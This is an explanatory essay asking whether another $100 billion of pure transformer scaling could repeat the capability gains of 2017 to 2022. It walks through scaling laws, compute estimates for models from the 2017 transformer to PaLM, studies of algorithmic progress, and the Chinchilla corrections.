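# Whether another $100 billion of pure transformer scaling could repeat the gains of 2017 to 2022

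## The question and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Engineers make one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it gives high probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of writing and code. Between 2017 and 2022, such models went from translating sentences to holding conversations and writing programs, while the computation used to train the largest ones grew about a hundred-thousandfold. Many people in the field concluded that the increase in size had caused most of this progress and that a further increase would do the same. People still disagree about whether spending another $100 billion on size, while changing little else, would repeat those gains.

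The dispute is partly about facts and partly about wording. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he doubted that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed". He then clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The two statements are consistent because steady improvement is different from transformation, a distinction that is lost when people ask only whether scaling "still works".

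### Tokens, parameters and the transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A small separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the study that made scaling laws well known, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model.

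Nearly all of these models share one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which compares a token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones, so that a pronoun can draw on the noun it stands for. A small two-layer network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum (the residual stream) helps the training signal reach every layer of a deep stack. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

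The number of parameters, N, summarizes such a model's size surprisingly well. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers to one with only 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers. Both have roughly 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they predicted text almost equally well despite their very different shapes.

### The two stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text and code. After each batch, an optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly to make the true tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. It consists mainly of fine-tuning on examples of good answers and of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens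 the behavior that earned high scores.

People who build models differ on how much pretraining and post-training each contribute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of using an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, takes a similar view in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). He writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools) lets the model apply it. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which would mean that post-training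 does more than unlock what was already there.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For pretraining a transformer there is a simple rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here D is the number of tokens the model processes. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations per token. Making a prediction uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text, which was a small share of the total in the models they studied.

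One of their standard runs took 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. The run processed the same text nearly six times, and every pass counts towards D. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Ten times that compute could allow ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or about 3.2 times as many of each. Research groups also count N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2020 study left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, while the later Chinchilla study counted them.

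### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the last three words these probabilities as it reaches them:

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |
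| Average (the loss) | | 2.30 |

The loss is 2.30. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of about 8.

Pachocki calls a model a compressor for the same reason. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to 3.3 bits per token. A model that predicts better can store the same text in fewer bits.

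No model can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text. For a model that gives probability p̂ to the next token, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines the loss after n tokens of context as

Lₙ = −E[log p̂(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)]

where E is the average over the text. Its minimum is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty left over for a predictor that knew the true probabilities exactly. People like different things, and nothing in "I really like" settles whether chocolate or cheese comes next. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens and compute, often includes an estimate of this floor. Researchers call the floor the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss.

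A model can have low loss on a text that people find hard. The practitioner's essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that good models often have lower loss on hard mathematics than on random web pages, because the logic of a proof limits what can come next, while a blogger can turn to any subject. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If a different tokenizer split "chocolate" in two, and the model gave the two pieces together the same probability of 0.02, the total of 6.91 would be spread over four tokens instead of three. The loss would fall to 1.73 even though the model predicted the text no better. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses from different model families are hard to compare, partly because their tokenizers and data differ.

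### What the question could mean

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* traces how the industry's use of "scaling" moved from parameters to compute, to data and its quality, and then to reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long held a broad version of the scaling hypothesis. The interview notes in Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, list data quality, training duration, a suitable objective and numerical stability alongside raw compute. A sceptical commentary in Fortune (2025) used a narrower meaning when it said that the "pure scaling of data and compute" might be hitting a wall. Amodei could accept that claim and still keep most of his broader hypothesis.

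From here on, pure scaling means increasing parameters, data and compute while keeping the transformer design, training recipe and post-training fixed. The starting point is the best recipe of late 2026, because "another" $100 billion would build on what developers know now. Scaling up a 2022 recipe would be a clean experiment, but nobody would spend $100 billion on a recipe that old. Counting all spending on larger pretraining runs would be closer to how companies budget, but a new run usually also changes the data mixture and design, so its success would not isolate the effect of size.

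A "fixed" recipe has to include rules for readjusting settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) and the batch size, because larger models train badly without those adjustments. Adding more tokens from the same data mixture counts as pure scaling, but replacing forum chatter with worked mathematics counts as algorithmic progress, meaning a change in design, data or recipe that reaches the same result with less compute. The distinction matters because *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* says better-chosen data is much of the reason tiny recent models outperform massive ones from a few years earlier. The essay presents this as a practitioner's judgement and does not measure how much of the improvement came from data.

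"Gains" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean lower loss or greater capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A fall in loss also doesn't show which abilities are new. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

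The gains of 2017 to 2022 that people want repeated were capability jumps, in which a new generation of models could reliably do kinds of task that the previous one could not. A few more points on a test that models already half pass would not count. Defining the gains by loss would make them easier to measure and avoid arguments about what makes a task new, but few people outside the laboratories are asking about loss.

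The $100 billion could mean the cost of one training run or the price of hardware that can be reused for many. An older estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis put the cost of training a transformer with a trillion parameters at about $300 million, for three months on 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Those machines would cost a few billion dollars, so a run of that length uses up roughly a tenth of their price. At that ratio, each run on $100 billion of hardware would cost perhaps $10 billion.

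A company's total spending is also a poor guide to the size of its training runs. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

The single run is the better test because it is the most favorable case for scaling. If a $100 billion run with a frozen recipe would not bring jumps like those of 2017 to 2022, a $10 billion run with the same recipe would not either, but if the larger run succeeded, the smaller one might still fail.

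### Three claims that people run together

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, distinguishes between the scaling law, the yearly growth in pretraining compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute. He thinks the law may well hold without any break in the trend. But in his assessment, yearly growth at the frontier had slowed from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and each tenfold increase was bringing less practical benefit than before. Ord made this assessment before OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, so his view of the practical value in particular may need revising.

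A scaling law can hold and still describe poor returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord reads from the 2020 study's graph that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that what had held up over all those orders of magnitude was "a pretty bad scaling relationship". How bad it is depends on how much a given drop in loss changes what a model can do. If a small drop near the floor greatly improves its abilities, more scaling may be worth the money even where the curve looks flat. The curve plots loss against compute, so it doesn't show how abilities change.

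Ord's distinction helps separate three claims that are often made together: that the scaling laws hold, that frontier models improve quickly, and that scale alone causes the improvement.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* restricts the clear scaling laws to the relation between a model's parameters, the amount of data from one fixed distribution, and the loss on held-out text from that distribution. A disappointing product does not refute such a law. The Fortune commentary took the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" as an early sign of the wall. But that remark was about what models can do, and loss could have kept falling exactly as the laws predicted.

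There is plenty of evidence that models have improved quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted those losses against dates, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better data or design. Mowshowitz reads the same chart as showing little change in pretraining before the acceleration, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. If he is right, OpenAI's models improved quickly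 for more than two years while scale contributed little.

The answer to the $100 billion question depends on the third claim, which is the hardest to test. Testing it requires comparisons that change only size, and companies competing to build the best model have little reason to run them at full scale. Even perfect comparisons might not fully separate the effect of scale from the effect of design. If a design change helps only in large models, as some researchers think the move to the transformer did, then part of the gain comes from design and scale together and can't be assigned to either one.

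## What produced the gains of 2017 to 2022

The first transformer, in June 2017, was a translation program that Google researchers had trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a general language model that it had trained on 6,144 of its own chips. Compute grew a hundred-thousandfold between these two training runs. Developers also changed much besides size in those five years, so the improvements can't simply be attributed to size.

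### Seven models and their compute

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | What it could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large version (June 2017) | 213 million | about 15 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Translate into German and French better than earlier systems |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | about 1.1 billion per pass | about 8 × 10¹⁷ per pass | Adapt to many language tasks, with fine-tuning for each |
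| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | about 28 billion | about 2.5 × 10²⁰ | Attempt tasks without fine-tuning, mostly badly |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | Little that was new in kind, but better scores than much larger models |
| PaLM (April 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Solve over half of a set of school mathematics problems, explain unfamiliar jokes |
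| ChatGPT (November 2022) | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | Follow instructions through a conversation |

The figures at both ends of this range hold up reasonably well. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) estimates training compute by multiplying the training time, the number of processors and an estimate of each one's speed. Its large model took 300,000 steps of one second each on eight processors, assumed to run at 9.5 trillion operations per second, which comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The assumed speed was probably too high. Half of the network reads the source sentence and the other half writes the translation, so each token passes through only about half of the parameters. Counting operations on that basis gives roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. For PaLM, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the figure in *Emergent Abilities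 of Large Language Models* (2022). The increase is therefore about 110,000-fold on the published numbers and perhaps 250,000-fold on the lower count, a little over five orders of magnitude in either case.

The 2017 transformer, however, took little compute to train even for its time. "Attention Is All You Need" compares it with earlier translation systems, some of which had used far more. Google's previous system took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to learn English to French, and the most compute-intensive entry, which combined the predictions of several models, took 1.2 × 10²¹. PaLM used about 2,100 times as much compute as that entry. Some of the growth in compute after the 2017 transformer therefore only returned the field to amounts it had already used on worse designs.

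The entries for GPT-1 and GPT-2 are the least certain. The reference page *GPT-1* lists a training corpus of about 800 million words, but the total compute depends on how many times OpenAI ran through it. For GPT-2, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimated 28 billion tokens by comparison with GPT-3's training data. If OpenAI repeated that text several times, the compute would be several times higher.

### What size did on its own

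GPT-3 is the best evidence that size mattered by itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All eight had the same basic design and processed 300 billion tokens from the same mixture, though the team adjusted the batch size and learning rate for each. Training the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as training the smallest. This is as close to pure scaling as anything in the period, although the amount of data did not grow with the number of parameters.

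"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, reported results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The largest model got 76% right with no examples and 86% when the prompt contained a few solved ones. Giving the smallest model the same kind of examples lowered its accuracy by almost 20%. Across many tasks, larger models similarly gained more from examples in the prompt. With this ability, called few-shot learning, a user could set up a new task by typing a few lines, whereas an engineer had previously needed thousands of labeled examples and a round of fine-tuning.

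Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 isolates the effect of size less well, because OpenAI also improved the training data. GPT-2 correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in a test called Natural Questions. GPT-3 answered 15% without examples and 30% with them, though a smaller model that Google had fine-tuned for such questions still did better. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out the better pages from a huge crawl of the web, removed near-duplicates, and sampled its preferred sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia about three times and less than half of the filtered crawl. Nobody trained a model of GPT-3's size on GPT-2's data to separate the effects of size and data.

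Few people recognized the jump when it happened. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls that many researchers were at first disappointed by GPT-3, because it was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately higher on benchmarks. Opinion changed within about six months, after people had used the model and shared what it wrote. Anyone judging a much larger model by its first benchmark scores could underestimate it in the same way.

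PaLM is harder to interpret. It used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and its most striking result was in arithmetic. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) report in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that it solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Children aged nine to twelve solve about 60%. An earlier system had reached 55%, but it needed a calculator, a second program to check answers, and fine-tuning on 7,500 such problems.

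PaLM reached 58% with a different prompting method, called chain-of-thought, in which the prompt contained eight worked problems with the intermediate steps written out. Narang and Chowdhery also suspect that the tokenizer helped, because it split every number into single digits. *Transformer models* (2023) lists several ways the network differed from a standard transformer, including a new activation function and a different method of encoding word positions. This evidence doesn't show how much of the 58% came from size. Narang and Chowdhery say that earlier models such as Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, had gained less from scale on this kind of reasoning, which suggests that the prompting made size more useful. Researchers still dispute whether such abilities arrive suddenly or only look sudden because of how tests are scored.

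*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), a follow-up to PaLM, makes it even harder to treat PaLM as a product of scale. It describes continuing PaLM's training with a different method, using about a thousandth of the original compute. The resulting model beat PaLM on reasoning, multilingual tasks and MMLU, a broad examination. Such a large improvement from so little compute suggests that the original training method fell well short of what the model could achieve.

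### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Individual models can't settle how the credit divides over the whole period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to settle it statistically. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard bodies of text, and found 231 models with enough information to use. They then took the scaling law from the Chinchilla study and allowed each parameter and each token to become more valuable as the years passed:

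N_eff = N · exp(a(Y − Y₀))  and  D_eff = D · exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b come from fitting the formula to the results. If a model from 2020 predicts text better than one from 2016 with the same parameters and data, the formula treats the newer model as if it were larger or trained on more data, and the difference measures algorithmic progress. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of "effective compute".

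Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, their central estimate gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

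They also divided the credit for the improvement from one model to another, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the factors (more parameters, more data, better algorithms) in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the loss. Across the pairs of models, compute received 60 to 95% of the credit. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, better algorithms received 24%. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, nearly all of the credit went to scale, with 63% for parameters and 30% for data, and only 7% went to better algorithms.

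That result favors the scaling view, but it only measures loss on Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text, so it leaves out everything that prompting and post-training contributed. The method can't separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data. Researchers also tended to introduce new methods and larger budgets together, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge makes their effects hard to separate. No model in their collection directly shows a 22,000-fold gain.

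### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in training efficiency, but all the tested improvements together, including the move to the transformer, produced a 7.9-fold improvement, far below 22,000-fold.

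They then trained a range of model sizes to see whether the gap widened with compute. The older design was the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. For each design they fitted

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the reducible loss falls, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with four of its newer components reverted to older versions came out at 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. So those later refinements made the transformer somewhat cheaper to train at every size, while the switch from the LSTM changed the slope.

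On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and got a factor of 352. They estimated another factor of 3.7 from correcting the ratio of data to parameters and 2.6 from everything else they counted. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

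The total is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to almost 36,000, even when the curves still match the measured losses at small scale. The difference in slope does look solid for small models, but its value at the frontier depends on that extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favored large scales.

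The two studies give very different estimates of the transformer's contribution. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was equivalent to about 8 times the compute at a budget of 10²² FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 352 at almost the same budget. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer as a fixed percentage cut in reducible loss, which could not represent a steeper slope. They also tried versions of their formula with exponents that changed over time, and these fit the data about equally well, so the historical record alone can't show which study is right.

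If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a good part of the gain came from the combination of scale and design. With their scaling exponents, increasing compute 100,000-fold would reduce an LSTM's reducible loss to 46% of its original value and a transformer's to 34%.

They also show that a measured rate of progress can mislead, because it depends on the baseline. In one series of modern transformers with growing budgets, efficiency rose 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It didn't rise relative to an ordinary transformer, because the only improvement in the series was a fixed factor of two. The second comparison applies to someone scaling up a 2026 recipe. The larger model keeps the transformer's slope, but current models already have it.

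### Changes that could happen only once

The switch from recurrent networks to transformers also let developers spread a training run over thousands of chips, which made the budgets of 2020 and 2022 usable. A recurrent network reads a text in order, and each step depends on the one before it, so extra processors can't speed up the reading of a single passage. A transformer handles all positions in the passage at once during training. A future design might bring a similar change in how quickly performance improves with scale, but that gain would not come from pure scaling.

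The second change corrected a mistake in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

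*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one to two tokens per parameter, against about 20 for Chinchilla. Google announced PaLM, the largest model of the period, only days after the Chinchilla study. PaLM had 1.4 tokens per parameter, so it did not benefit from the move to a higher ratio, and most of the benefit went to later models. Developers who already use a good ratio can gain nothing more from this change. They also need far more text for each further increase in compute than the old advice implied.

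The 2017 run used eight processors for half a week, and training compute then grew about elevenfold a year until PaLM in 2022. Large companies could keep up that pace because the early runs cost very little compared with what they could afford. The same total growth from 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would end at 10³¹ FLOP.

### InstructGPT and the part that post-training played

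The last jump of the period, from a model that continues text to one that people can talk to, came more from post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, a tiny amount of data compared with the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3.

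People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining the smaller model had taken about 130 times less compute, so on this measure a modest amount of human feedback outweighed a hundredfold increase in scale. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

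The judges compared answers to the kind of request that OpenAI's customers sent, nearly half of which asked the model to write something, so their preference doesn't show that the small model was more capable. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could often do less common tasks, such as summarizing code, if someone prompted it carefully. Their training even lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation until they mixed ordinary pretraining text back in. This suggests that GPT-3 already had many of the abilities and that post-training made them reliable and easy to use. Because a capability jump requires reliability, that improvement was part of the jump.

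ChatGPT followed in November 2022. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes it as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web interface, and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would become. If that description is right, the release that persuaded the public that AI had greatly improved was not much larger in scale than GPT-3.

### What "comparable gains" must mean

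Compute grew by about five factors of ten over this period, from about 2 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting from the most expensive translation system of 2017 instead would give a little over three. The higher number fits the usual claim better, because people who point to this period nearly always begin with the first transformer.

Scaling a fixed training recipe would also have to make up for the efficiency gains that accompanied the growth in compute. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, five years of these gains were equivalent to about 180 times the compute, or a little over two more tenfold steps, although their confidence interval allows for less than one. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply roughly one step for the changes made after the transformer, excluding better data and tokenizers. Matching the whole improvement in loss through compute alone might therefore take six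 or seven tenfold steps.

The capability jumps are harder to count, but four stand out. GPT-2 attempted tasks it hadn't been trained for, GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples, PaLM worked through problems with several steps, and ChatGPT followed instructions in conversation. The evidence that scale produced the jump is strongest for few-shot learning, which improved with size across the eight GPT-3 models. PaLM's reasoning needed both scale and a new way of prompting. Conversation came mainly from post-training, so it would be unfair to expect pure scaling to produce another jump of that kind.

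A reasonable standard for repeating the gains of 2017 to 2022 is at least two new abilities as broad as few-shot learning that are absent or unreliable in the best models of late 2026 but reliable in the larger model. A weaker standard is a single jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about a thousand times more compute, along with better data. The compute needed for a jump varies, however. PaLM showed new abilities with less than ten times GPT-3's compute, so a run with less than a thousandfold increase could still produce a jump, especially if people find a better way to use the model.

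## How prediction loss falls as compute grows

The link from compute to loss is the best measured step between spending money on training and getting a more capable model. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models, then fit a formula to their losses to predict the loss of larger ones. They have corrected these formulas twice since 2020, and both corrections change what to expect from a very large training run.

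### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They also varied the batch size, the length of the passages and the shape of the network. As long as neither of the other two factors held the model back, loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076  L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095  L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

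N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants that depend on the tokenizer. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. Six tenfold increases in compute therefore halve the loss, which agrees with the millionfold increase that Ord read from the graph. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the line for compute stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude.

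These formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so they predict that loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually", but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

### Why the study favored oversized models

The advice to use most new compute for more parameters came from the same experiments, which found that the best model size grew as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run. While it is high, the parameters keep overshooting good values, and the loss improves considerably once the rate falls and they settle. Kaplan and colleagues planned nearly all their runs for the same 130 billion tokens, and the rate reached zero only at the end. A loss recorded after 20 billion tokens was therefore higher than the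 final loss of a run planned for 20 billion tokens would have been, because the parameters had not yet settled.

Short training runs therefore looked worse than they were. This mattered most at small compute budgets, where short runs are often the best choice, and smaller models trained for longer looked better there as a result. At larger budgets, the runs came closer to their planned length and the distortion faded. The best model size therefore seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

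The former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida calls this a bug in the original law, according to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report with a sensational headline. The report adds that lowering the learning rate to zero flattens the end of every training curve, which can make it look as if the model has nothing more to learn from data.

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), a review by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, gives a different explanation, which is that the two studies counted parameters differently. A network with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers has about 85 million parameters in its layers and another 39 million in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues left out that table, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters but a tiny share of a big one's. Their count therefore grew proportionally faster than the full number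 of parameters. Both explanations can be right, since both effects make the slope too steep.

### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and used mostly larger models, up to 16 billion parameters. They then used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and tokens.

One method trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, then found the size of the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Another fixed the compute at nine levels, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size at each level. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones because the compute ran out after too few tokens. The best size was in between, where the loss was lowest. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 in the first method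 and C^0.49 in the second.

The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The fit gave

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

In this version, the best model size grows as C^0.46, so under all three methods, parameters and tokens should grow by similar amounts. Hoffmann and colleagues directly compared their recommendation with the one from 2020 at 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their recommendation, reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, close to the 2020 recommendation.

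### Putting models into the formula

For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

This is the loss such a model should have on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's tokenizer, which OpenAI did not measure. The shortage of data adds about four times as much to the loss as the shortage of parameters. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.94.

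Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

after rounding. Chinchilla used nearly twice GPT-3's compute, but that explains less than half of the improvement. With GPT-3's budget and Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, the predicted loss is 1.96.

Now suppose a developer uses one hundred times Chinchilla's compute to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. The two reducible terms fall to 0.04 and 0.09, which halves the reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.12. The total loss falls to 1.81, and the perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1. That run would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is no longer extraordinary at the frontier.

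### The corrected constants

These constants have a flaw of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit without access to the original data. They downloaded the paper and extracted a graph in which the position of each dot gave a model's size and compute and its color gave the loss. This recovered 240 usable training runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. Their fit was

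L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two reasons for the difference. The published paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the values it minimized so small that it stopped before finding the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake.

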